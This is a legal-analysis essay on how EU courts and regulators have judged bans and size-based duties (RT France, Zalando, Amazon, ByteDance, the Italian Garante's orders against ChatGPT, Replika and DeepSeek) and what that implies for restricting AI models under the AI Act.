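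As evidence of control, the Council cited the channel's ownership and funding. It also cited the RT group's editor-in-chief, who had described the group as an "information arm" for use against the West at crucial moments such as wartime, and had referred to RT France's journalists as hers. RT France insisted it was independent, but when the judges asked which rules guaranteed this, it could not name any.

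To show propaganda, the Council submitted articles from the months before the invasion and programmes from its first four days. The court went through the programmes almost half-day by half-day. Guests called the invasion a defensive or police operation, and the presenters rarely contradicted them. Like the Russian government, on-screen banners described Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of Ukraine, as republics. RT France submitted clips in which other guests disagreed, but the court found that many were cut short or broadcast at other times, and thought they did not show balanced coverage overall.

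All this evidence was public and older than the ban, but the Council submitted it to the court only with its defence. RT France argued that the Council was trying to justify the ban after the event. The court accepted the evidence. It also found the general reasons in the preamble specific enough, because RT France knew the context and could see why they applied to it.

The evidence showed what the channel had broadcast but not its effect. The judgment cites no audience figures and no research on whether the broadcasts changed viewers' minds. The court relied instead on the European Court of Human Rights' description of the general power of television, and on the Council's view that the broadcasts could threaten public order and security.

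The Commission would have a similar gap in its evidence about how many people will misuse a model, and could cite RT France to argue that it does not have to wait for the harm to occur. But the judges in that case had a public record of the broadcasts, whereas the parties in an AI case might disagree even about what the model can do.

### Milder measures and a temporary ban

RT France argued that a complete ban destroyed the essence of its freedom of expression under Article 11. The General Court disagreed because the ban was temporary and reversible, and the company could still do research and interviews in the EU and produce programmes for broadcast elsewhere. The ban had two legitimate aims: to protect public order and security in the EU and to put pressure on Russia to end the war. The court accepted that the ban could help achieve both, given the Council's broad discretion in foreign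 policy.

At the necessity step, the court rejected in a single paragraph four milder measures the Council could have taken: banning the channel in only some Member States, banning only some forms of distribution, banning only some types of content, or requiring an on-screen warning. It considered a ban on particular content practically impossible to enforce against a rolling news channel, and thought a warning would have little effect.

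In the final weighing, the court gave great importance to peace and security and little protection to the broadcasts. It cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. In one sentence, it dismissed the public's right to receive the programmes, reasoning that if the EU could stop the channel from broadcasting them, it could also stop people from receiving them. RT France also said the ban would bankrupt it, but it gave no evidence, and the judges noted that the Russian state funded its parent company.

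In December 2022 the law firm Elvinger Hoss reported that the Council had extended the ban (*EU General Court confirms certain sanctions in the context of Ukrainian crisis*, 2022). RT France announced in January 2023 that it was closing because the French authorities had frozen its funds under a later round of sanctions (EU Reporter, *Pro-Kremlin channel Russia Today says France operation closing*, 2023), so the closure does not prove that the broadcasting ban was irreversible. But the ban has lasted, and in July 2026 the Court of Justice interpreted it in a German criminal case against three people who had put RT videos on a free website. The Court said in a press release that the ban applies to anyone responsible for making the content available, even without payment (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

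A provider should therefore check what would end a "temporary" order. The General Court stressed that the Council could continue the ban only by a new decision, and only while both the war and the propaganda went on. An order against a model would be easier to defend if it expired on a fixed date unless renewed, or ended once independent testers confirmed that the provider had repaired a named safeguard.

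### Whether the review was too lenient

The media law scholars Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof wrote in their commentary *RT France v. Council* (2022) that the judgment was arguably a "deeply-problematic application" of European free-expression law. Their journal article *Freedom of Expression and the EU's Ban on Russia Today* (2022) is subtitled "a dangerous Rubicon crossed".

The judges' treatment of milder measures strengthens this criticism. They largely accepted the Council's view that only a complete ban would work, and did not ask for evidence that narrower restrictions had failed anywhere. They relied repeatedly on NIT v Moldova, in which the European Court of Human Rights had upheld the loss of a television channel's licence a few months earlier. But the Moldovan regulator had first imposed a series of lighter penalties on that channel, while the French regulator had imposed none on RT France.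 The judges considered the absence of French penalties irrelevant to whether the programmes were propaganda, but it still mattered to whether a milder response might have been enough.

European officials welcomed the ruling. Euronews reported that Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, said there was no place in the EU for manipulation that justified Russia's war. That defends the ban as a policy, but there is also a legal case for the judgment. The court examined the facts in detail, using material that RT France had published, and gave the company a decision before the first ban expired. The court could hardly expect the Council to test different warning labels in the first week of a war. Russia, which was waging the war, also funded the channel and, on the court's findings, controlled it, so RT France was very different from an independent newspaper with unpopular opinions.

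The RT France judgment is persuasive on the facts and on the urgency of the first ban, though the argument from urgency weakens each time the Council extends the ban. The judgment is much weaker on necessity, because the judges accepted predictions that the Council had hardly supported.

### What carries over to a model withdrawal

A withdrawal order would affect a named provider individually, so the provider could invoke Kadi II and demand a solid factual basis. That judgment concerned asset freezes, but its reasoning rests on Article 47, which is not limited to sanctions. Courts could follow it and still review technical assessments more lightly, because they could require proof that the tests took place and produced the stated results.

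The security aim would also apply to frontier AI. RT France shows that a serious threat can outweigh even severe losses for one company, and that urgency can justify acting first and hearing the company afterwards. The Commission would have to show that its case was urgent, for example because attackers had just bypassed the model's safeguards and were already using the model against hospitals.

The Commission could not so easily claim the Council's discretion. The Council was conducting foreign policy, where the Treaties give it wide freedom to choose its response and its targets. The Commission would be applying the AI Act, an internal-market law, and would have to meet that law's conditions. The ban on RT France was also meant partly to put pressure on the Russian government, so the court could treat it as useful even without knowing how many viewers it had protected. The Commission would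 have no such second aim when withdrawing a model for safety reasons, so the withdrawal would have to make people safer.

The court gave RT France's broadcasts little protection because they contained war propaganda and an aggressor state controlled the channel. A provider could also distinguish its general-purpose model, which mostly writes code and answers ordinary questions, and argue that software is easier to restrict selectively than live television. The Commission would then need evidence that selective limits do not work, such as tests in which users regain the dangerous function within hours.

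RT France would be a closer precedent if the Council itself imposed sanctions on a provider. The EU has had a sanctions regime for cyberattacks since 2019, and the Council might use it against a company controlled by a hostile government that was using the company's model to attack European networks. The Council would have its foreign-policy discretion, but under Kadi II it would still have to prove the company's role in the attacks if the company denied it.

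## Zalando, Amazon and ByteDance: risk presumed from size

The Council could justify its ban on RT France only with evidence about that particular channel. Legislation can spare an authority much of this work by tying the consequences to a numerical threshold. The authority then only has to show that a company is above the threshold. If the law lets the company argue for different treatment, the company has to explain why it deserves it.

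Two EU regulations from 2022 use numbers in this way for large online services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses the harm that such services can do to society. Its strictest duties apply to any online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and a company above that threshold cannot escape them by showing that its platform is harmless. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. It presumes that a company above a certain size is a gatekeeper, but the company may rebut the presumption.

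### The users that Zalando could not separate

The Berlin company Zalando sells clothes on its website and lets other traders sell there through its Partner Programme. The site had more than 83 million monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Court upholds Zalando very large online platform status*. On 25 April 2023 the Commission designated it a "very large online platform", the DSA's term for a platform above the threshold.

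The DSA's rules on platforms cover services that publish information supplied by other people, so they don't apply to Zalando's own sales. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* explains that the company therefore wanted its user count to exclude people who bought only from Zalando and ignored its partners' offers.

On 3 September 2025 the General Court agreed that Zalando was not a platform when it sold its own goods. But because Zalando could not tell which users had been exposed to its partners' offers, the Commission could assume that all of them had been, as Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge* reports. The court also rejected Zalando's arguments that the rules breached legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality.

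The missing data therefore counted against Zalando. This is defensible, since Zalando designed the site and could record what its visitors saw much more easily than the Commission could. To fall below the threshold, Zalando would have had to exclude more than 38 million people, nearly half of its users.

Zalando announced on the day of the judgment that it would appeal. MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025) summarises its two complaints, that the court had not settled how platforms should count their users and that Zalando's curated range of products created no systemic risk. The complaint about counting has some merit, because a threshold provides certainty only if companies know whom to count. The argument about curation is harder to make because the law designates platforms by their number of users.

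### Amazon's challenge to the threshold

In February 2023, Amazon announced that its online store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it accepted that this put the store above the threshold. It sued over the designation, arguing that the threshold was unlawful when applied to online marketplaces. Companies can rarely challenge EU legislation directly, but they may challenge it when contesting a decision based on it.

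In *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the duties that come with designation as a very large platform limit the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), because they can be expensive and affect how a company organises its work. Such a platform must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, pay for an independent audit, and offer at least one version of its recommendations that does not rely on profiling the customer. It must also publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, give approved researchers access to data, and pay the Commission a supervisory fee.

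The court then asked only whether the duties were manifestly inappropriate for their aims. Amazon did not claim that the duties destroyed the essence of its freedom, and the court observed that Amazon could still bring buyers and sellers together, as a marketplace does.

Amazon's main argument was that marketplaces do not create systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not depend on each other and so do not form a system. The court replied that this was irrelevant because the DSA is concerned with risks to society as a whole, which arise when a service reaches a significant part of the population.

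Amazon also argued that the advertisements and reviews on its site are mainly about products, so they do not threaten elections or public health. The court pointed to Amazon's advertising rules, which ban political campaigning, religious advocacy and pictures of children cycling without helmets. An AI provider's safeguards could count against it in the same way. A provider that has trained its model to refuse questions about nerve agents will find it hard to deny that users ask them, although the refusals do not prove that the model could answer them well.

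The most obvious risk was the sale of dangerous or illegal goods. Amazon admitted that these could appear on any marketplace, but said they were more common on small ones, which care less about their reputation. The court answered that a large marketplace makes a dangerous product available to more people. Even if Amazon's checks had worked so far, the store might expose many people to illegal content in future. The General Court had taken a similar view of the field data on insecticides, which showed a good record but could not rule out a risk.

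### The milder rules Amazon proposed

Amazon argued that the legislature could have left marketplaces out, opened the advertising archive only to researchers and authorities, assessed each platform's societal effect individually, or let companies rebut a presumption, as the DMA does. The General Court held that the availability of a milder rule was not enough to show a breach of Article 16, because the legislature only had to avoid a manifestly inappropriate rule. This test is more lenient than the one in Sky Österreich, where the Court of Justice upheld free news extracts only after finding that a higher fee would not have served the aim equally well. But the General Court added that Amazon's alternatives would in any case have been less effective.

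When drafting the DSA, the Commission considered assessing platforms individually but rejected this as slower, more expensive and legally uncertain. Amazon replied that the extra work would be manageable because there were so few very large platforms, but it did not deny that individual assessment would take longer and cost more. The court rejected Amazon's argument on that basis. A legislature may therefore choose a threshold that catches some harmless companies, because assessing each company would delay the duties and use up the regulator's resources.

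Amazon also complained that the Commission's impact assessment had underestimated the costs. The court replied that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment and is not bound by one, so mistakes in it do not by themselves make a law disproportionate. It cited the Mobility Package judgment, in which the Court of Justice had nevertheless annulled the hauliers' duty for lack of information. The two results are compatible because the legislature needs some basis for judging a measure's effects, but a company that finds faults in that basis must still show that the effects are excessive. Neither Amazon nor the trade association supporting it estimated what marketplaces would have to spend on changing their computer systems.

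Amazon's arguments based on its other rights also failed. The duties did not deprive it of its property (Article 17), since it still owned the store. Treating large marketplaces differently from small ones, or from retailers that sell only their own goods, was not arbitrary. A retailer that sells only its own goods knows what it publishes, whereas Amazon's store carries offers from several million sellers and the law generally exempts it from liability for illegal content it does not know about. The duty to offer recommendations without profiling did limit Amazon's commercial expression (Article 11), but customers who preferred personalised recommendations could keep them.

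The court applied a stricter test to the right to private life (Article 7), which also protects a company's confidential information, and asked whether a less intrusive measure could reasonably have worked just as well. Amazon still lost, partly because it suggested no alternative to giving researchers access to its data. A provider that objects to handing over confidential safety tests should therefore propose an alternative that would serve the same purpose, such as letting inspectors read them on its premises.

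It is unclear whether Amazon has appealed.

### How a company can rebut a presumption

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had the opportunity Amazon wanted to rebut a presumption based on size. Under the DMA, a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions, each of which is presumed to be met when the company reaches certain numerical thresholds.

| Condition | Figures that trigger the presumption |
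|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three Member States |
| Its service is an important gateway through which businesses reach customers | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
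| Its position is entrenched and durable | User numbers above both of those thresholds in each of the last three years |

ByteDance was worth more than €75 billion, and TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022. In court, ByteDance accepted that all three presumptions applied to it.

The DMA lets a company in this position present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, it does not meet the conditions. The Commission may open a market investigation only if those arguments "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. Otherwise, it may designate the company straight away.

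In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the General Court held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its arguments undermine the presumption, which is less than conclusive proof. The court relied on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA to reject ByteDance's argument that it only had to raise doubts. The Commission had written that ByteDance needed "convincing" evidence, which would have been too strict if it meant conclusive evidence. But the court found that the Commission had used the word only once and had applied the correct standard in practice.

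A company accused of joining a cartel can defend itself by casting doubt on the Commission's evidence. But under the DMA, once the Commission has established that a company exceeds the thresholds, the company loses if the evidence remains inconclusive, so it bears more than an evidential burden.

The General Court also made sure companies had a real chance to rebut the presumptions. Companies may use evidence that is not numerical, as long as it relates directly to the thresholds. The DMA lists examples of relevant evidence, but for an entrenched position it mentions only the number of years above the user thresholds. If nothing else counted, no company that had passed those thresholds for three years could rebut the presumption. The Commission also may not expect a company to take "excessive or unrealistic steps". An AI provider could still have to explain how its safeguards work.

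### Why ByteDance's evidence failed

ByteDance argued that it earned little in the EU and that most of its market value came from China. The court replied that ByteDance could use that value to strengthen its position in Europe. If cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, ByteDance had to prove it, and it had not.

ByteDance also argued that users were not tied to TikTok. By its figures, about 82 per cent of them also used Instagram and 77 per cent Facebook, while only 48 per cent of Instagram's users and 38 per cent of Facebook's used TikTok. The court found this unsurprising, because both networks already had large audiences when TikTok launched in the EU in 2018. The figures also did not measure how much time people spent on each network, and TikTok was ahead on that measure, especially among the young.

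Microsoft had succeeded with a similar argument about its search engine Bing and its browser Edge. It gave the Commission data showing that Bing was 25 times smaller than Google Search and that Edge was ten times smaller than Chrome. TikTok, by contrast, had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA’s Little Piece of Heaven* notes that other services have also rebutted the presumption.

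In court, ByteDance offered a new comparison, in which TikTok had only 5 to 10 per cent of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges refused to consider it because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission. A company has to submit its arguments with its notification, and may add new ones in court only to answer a point it could not comment on earlier. The Commission designated ByteDance about two months after the notification. An AI provider would need its test results ready before a similar procedure began.

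The Commission wrongly dismissed ByteDance's EU turnover and advertising figures as irrelevant. It also found that ByteDance had an "ecosystem" of connected services without first letting the company comment, which breached its right to be heard. These errors did not invalidate the designation. Low turnover could not rebut the presumption by itself, the advertising figures covered only some of the businesses on TikTok, and the Commission had other grounds that held even if ByteDance had no ecosystem.

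These errors mattered less because ByteDance bore the burden of proof. The Commission needed only one sound reason to reject each of ByteDance's arguments. If the Commission had borne the burden, each error might have left a gap in its case.

ByteDance appealed on 26 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU*. The Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice heard the appeal on 12 May 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) describes it as the first gatekeeper case to reach that court. Crofts (2026) reports in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* that ByteDance told the judges it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it outright.

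That argument has some appeal, because a company that could already prove it was not a gatekeeper would hardly need an investigation. But the General Court did not require outright proof, and the word "manifestly" comes from the DMA itself. If the Court of Justice lowered the standard, more companies would get an investigation, but they would still have to produce evidence first.

### Applying the reasoning to AI models

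All three companies could carry on their business while complying with their duties. The General Court noted that the DSA left the essence of Amazon's freedom to conduct a business intact, which it could not so easily say of an order to withdraw a provider's only model. The judgments therefore support a law that requires providers of large models to test them, report incidents and give researchers access, but they offer much less support for a law that bans a model merely because of its size. Such a ban would have the same fault as Denmark's blanket approach to fortified food.

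A threshold can still help an authority that later wants to restrict a model. If the law makes every large provider assess its model and keep records, the Commission can use the results as evidence about that model, though it would still have to justify the restriction.

A count of 45 million users is also more closely connected to harm than the figures available for AI models. If a marketplace offers a faulty phone charger, the number of people who visit the site affects how many may buy it. The AI Act instead relies on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. More compute generally makes a model more capable, but a better training method can achieve the same result with less. A capable model may also be poor at the tasks that worry regulators, or have safeguards that work.

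Counting an AI model's users would not solve this problem. It would suit risks that grow with the audience, such as voter manipulation, but one user might be enough to build a biological weapon. A threshold based on users would also miss a dangerous model released to only a few hundred customers.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, so an AI provider has a stronger claim than Amazon to a chance to rebut the presumption of risk. The provider could not rely solely on the small number of frontier models, since the court was not persuaded when Amazon made the same point about platforms. A better argument would be that compute is too weak an indicator of danger, particularly if the law attached severe consequences to it.

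To rebut such a presumption, the provider would need evidence about the presumed capability. Tests showing that a model performs far worse than its leading rivals at hacking and biology would be comparable to Microsoft's data on Bing. Arguments about the model's benefits would probably fail if the law presumed only capability, just as the DMA excludes efficiency arguments. ByteDance also argued that designation would burden a challenger to the established platforms, but the General Court agreed with the Commission that this had no direct bearing on the presumptions.

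The Commission cannot create such a presumption on its own. In Zalando, it assumed that every user had seen the partners' offers, but only to fill a gap in the company's data when applying a threshold set by the legislature. An authority that restricts an AI service under a law without a threshold must start with what that service has done or is likely to do.

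## ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek: the Italian orders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, stopped ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek between 2023 and 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data. The GDPR requires companies to be able to prove that they comply. The Garante used no numerical threshold and did not have to predict a disaster.

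### How the GDPR divides the burden

A chatbot provider handles personal data when it trains a model on web pages that mention people, when users open accounts, and when they type in information about themselves or others. The provider cannot answer a message without processing it, so an order to stop processing the data of people in Italy shuts down the service there.

Article 5(1) of the GDPR requires companies to use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and to keep it accurate. Under Article 5(2), the company must "be able to demonstrate compliance" with these principles, a duty known as accountability. Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a contract with that person or the company's legitimate interests, and the company must identify it before it starts using the data. The authority does not have to prove that no legal basis exists,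 because a company that cannot show it chose one in time is in breach.

The Court of Justice applied the accountability principle in a damages case in December 2023, after hackers had stolen the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that the agency had to prove its security was adequate, although the theft alone did not show that it was inadequate.

The authority, in turn, must justify the measure it chooses. Article 58(2) lets it warn or reprimand a company, order it to comply by a deadline, restrict or ban its processing temporarily or permanently, and fine it. Under Recital 129, each measure should be appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and the authority should give its reasons and hear the company first. Even if a company is found in breach because it cannot show compliance, the authority must therefore justify a ban if an order with a deadline might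 have been enough.

### Replika's missing age check

Replika is a "virtual friend" chatbot that users can set up as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. In early 2023, journalists tested it and reported that it gave children unsuitable answers. The Garante then made its own checks and found that the sign-up page asked for a name, an email address and a gender but not an age, and that the chatbot carried on even when users said they were minors. Reviewers in the app stores had complained of sexual content. The app stores rated Replika as suitable from 17, but its terms of service banned only children under 13 and let older minors use it with a parent's permission.

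The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) required Luka, the American company behind Replika, to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Garante also found that the privacy policy did not explain how Luka used children's data. Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for that use, because minors cannot validly make such contracts under Italian law.

The order cites no expert study and no case of a child being harmed. The Garante needed neither, because the GDPR required Luka to have safeguards and anyone who opened an account could see they were missing. The Garante also said more broadly that a product designed to influence people's moods could increase the risks to vulnerable users, but it gave no evidence of how large that danger was.

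The Garante's president signed the order alone. The authority's internal rules allow this in urgent cases when the four-member panel cannot meet in time, but the order lapses unless the panel ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done and to submit anything that might justify the infringements. Like RT France, it could defend itself only after the ban had begun.

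Luka blocked access from Italy and asked the Garante twice that spring to lift the ban. The Garante heard the company on 31 May and agreed on 22 June to suspend the ban if Luka met six conditions, which are listed in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy before they signed up, ask their age, and stop rejected minors from immediately entering a different date of birth. It also had to give users an easy way to exercise their data rights. Before reopening in Italy, it had to submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users report inappropriate replies. In July Luka told the Garante that it had met all six conditions.

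### ChatGPT's four weeks offline

The Garante opened its ChatGPT inquiry after press reports of a bug on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The order that stopped the service ten days later does not mention the bug. In that order, the Garante (2023) found that OpenAI did not tell people it was using their data and had no adequate legal basis for training its algorithms on that data. ChatGPT also produced inaccurate information about people. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but OpenAI did not check their age.

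The ChatGPT order gives much less evidence than the Replika order. It refers to numerous media reports and a "verification", but gives no example of a false statement about a person or an unsuitable answer to a child. The Garante's public statement, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, adds only that tests had confirmed the inaccuracies. Some findings needed little more evidence, because anyone could check whether OpenAI had published a privacy notice or asked for a user's age.

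The president again signed alone, and the panel ratified the order on 8 April. In a mailing-list post quoted by Benedetto (2023), the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected within days that the order gave no reasons for its extraordinary urgency. His criticism is fair, because ChatGPT had been open to the public for four months and a general reference to children does not explain why the panel could not have met first.

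According to the order, the ban covered adults too because the Garante could not confine it to children without an age check. But this does not show why the Garante could not have given OpenAI a few weeks to add one while the service stayed online.

OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Its managers met the Garante's panel by video on 5 April, and the company asked for the ban to end. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, of which OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April before the service could return:

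- It had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT, and show users a privacy notice when they registered.
- People in Italy had to be able to object to the use of their data and to have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased.
- OpenAI could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It had to choose between consent and legitimate interest.
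- Users had to pass an age gate based on the age they declared.

The last two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for stronger age checks by 31 May and run a public information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 17 days after the Garante set its terms.

The quick return can be used to argue both for and against the necessity of the ban. OpenAI could say that a company able to make the changes in 17 days would have made them under an ordinary compliance order. The Garante could reply that OpenAI moved so quickly because it had lost access to a large market. No court appears to have examined the point, since OpenAI challenged the later fine in court, not the ban.

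### DeepSeek and a two-day inquiry

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked two Chinese companies that run the DeepSeek chatbot how they used personal data, citing a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy (Garante's *IA* (2025)). The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed their app from the Italian app stores. They also claimed that the GDPR did not apply to them.

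The Garante checked on 30 January and found that the app was no longer available, but people in Italy could still open the website and existing users could still log in. The GDPR therefore applied, because it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The full panel banned the processing that day.

The grounds in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) mostly concern missing information. The companies had not answered the main questions or appointed a representative in the EU, and their privacy policy was incomplete, was available only in English, and did not state a legal basis for each use of data. The Garante also found that storing the data in China breached the GDPR's security rules, without explaining what made the storage insecure. The order doesn't mention children.

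The Garante called this restriction "definitive", whereas the bans on Replika and ChatGPT had been provisional. It set no conditions for DeepSeek's return, but it also opened an investigation and reserved the right to decide further. A permanent ban pending an investigation is hard to defend as the least restrictive measure. The best argument for it is that a compliance order would have been pointless against companies that denied the law applied to them. The Garante's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close to that argument when it links the ban to the companies' wholly insufficient reply.

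The order covered the processing of personal data in the DeepSeek service. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, so other companies could still run them on their own computers.

### The fines and the missing proof

The Garante continued both earlier inquiries after the chatbots were allowed back. It fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign (Chiara, 2025). The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to it, had given people inadequate information, had not checked users' ages, and had not run the campaign required in April 2023. It also found that OpenAI had not proved it had identified a legal basis before it began training the models behind ChatGPT. Under Article 5(2), that lack of proof was itself part of the infringement.

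Luka's €5 million fine, announced in the Garante's press release *AI* (2025), shows how demanding this duty can be. Luka had submitted an impact assessment that discussed the legal bases for running the chatbot and for developing its model. But the assessment was undated and unsigned, so Luka could not use it to prove that it had identified those bases before the ban of 2 February 2023. The assessment also invoked legitimate interest without the analysis needed to support it.

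Luka argued that the Dutch authority should handle the case because some of Luka's decision-makers worked in the Netherlands. It gave no company name, address or registration document for a Dutch establishment, so the Garante kept the case. Luka also said that its mobile app had an age gate before the ban, but this contradicted the Garante's own checks. When the Garante opened formal proceedings in February 2024, Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing.

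Luka has challenged the fine in court. In its May 2025 announcement, the Garante described the challenge as pending and opened a new investigation into how Luka had trained its model.

### What the Rome court decided

OpenAI challenged its fine on ten grounds, including the legal basis for training, the size of the fine and the proportionality of the information campaign. In March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, finding that the Garante had no power to adopt it.

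The GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule normally assigns a case that affects several Member States to the authority of the state where the company has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment when the Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, so the Garante was entitled to start. But on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and the court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

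It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to that opinion, a company that acquires its first EU establishment during a case benefits from the one-stop shop as long as no authority has taken a final decision. The Garante decided almost nine months too late.

The Garante replied that the rule covered only continuing infringements, which it had referred to Ireland, and that it could still punish those that had ended before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. An authority would have to determine the nature of each infringement before knowing whether it had jurisdiction, and one case could be split between two countries. The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of the infringement should apply, but the court answered that only the facts had changed, not the law. It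 also noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The court left OpenAI's other nine grounds undecided. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, said the court had overturned the substance of the Garante's decision, but the court's reasons, published in May, contradict that. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the result a procedural defeat for the Garante that is in practice a defeat on the merits. That is right about the fine, but OpenAI has not won a ruling that its training was lawful.

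PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) presents the outcome as a loophole. The rule does let a company move a pending case to another country by establishing itself there. But OpenAI told the court that it had founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban. The Garante could also have avoided the annulment by transferring the file.

The 2023 ban came before Ireland took over, so the judgment does not cast doubt on it. Today the Garante would find it harder to impose a similar ban on a provider with a recognised establishment in another Member State. It would have to leave the case to that state's authority or use Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows provisional measures where people's rights need urgent protection. If it used Article 66, it would have to justify the urgency, which it barely did in its ChatGPT order.

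### Why the orders are weak precedent for a safety case

The Italian orders show that an authority can halt an AI service within days if the law already requires the company to demonstrate compliance. They are much weaker evidence of what EU courts would accept, because no court appears to have reviewed any of the three bans for proportionality.

The orders also rested on facts that were easy to check. The Garante could open an account and see that the service didn't ask for the user's age, or read a privacy policy and find no legal basis in it. Luka could hardly deny that its impact assessment was undated, whereas a provider could dispute almost any estimate of how much its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

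The Garante may ban processing to enforce data protection law, but it cannot use that power merely because a model is dangerous. A provider could have a valid legal basis, a clear privacy notice and strict age checks, and still sell a model that helps people attack power grids. OpenAI could meet almost all of the conditions for ChatGPT's return without changing what the model could do.

The protection of minors comes closest to a safety ground, because the Garante objected to what the chatbots might tell children as well as to how the companies handled data. An age gate can keep children away from an unsuitable chatbot, but it does not stop adults from misusing the model.

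Safety legislation could make an authority's task easier, as the GDPR did for the Garante, by requiring providers to complete and date a risk assessment before release. An authority could then act on a missing assessment almost as quickly as the Garante acted on a missing age check. It would still have to show what was wrong with an assessment that was complete and on time.

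## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models: who must show what

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, but it sets no figure for how much risk may remain. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, and no EU court appears to have interpreted the provisions yet. Where the wording is unclear, the best guide is therefore the case law on antibiotics, sanctions and large platforms.

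### Crossing the compute threshold

The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". These include models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplications).

Developers often estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold. Providers can make this estimate before training begins. Under Article 52, in the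 European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended in July 2026, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

The Commission therefore has almost nothing to prove at this stage. With its notification, the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and the relevant provider was not able to demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk. The AI Act has no intermediate stage like the investigation that ByteDance sought under the Digital Markets Act.

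A provider could argue that the word "and" sets two conditions for a rejection, so well-substantiated arguments would succeed even if they left some doubt. The Commission would answer that the arguments must "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk and are insufficient if they do not. The Commission's reading seems more natural. It places the burden of justification on the provider, which is easier to defend here than it would be for a ban, because classification only adds duties and the provider can still sell the model.

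A provider that notifies the Commission before training ends has a harder task, because it must submit its arguments with the notification, when it has no finished model to test. Article 52 contains no express procedure for raising the matter again if the finished model turns out to be weak. The Act provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission itself has designated.

The Commission may designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission must then justify the designation using criteria in an annex to the Act. According to the Commission's FAQ, these include how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. The provider may ask for reassessment after six months, but it must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission may also change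 the threshold without waiting for the legislature.

### Showing that the risk is under control

Once a model falls into the category, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires its provider to evaluate it and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which experts try to make the model do something dangerous. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

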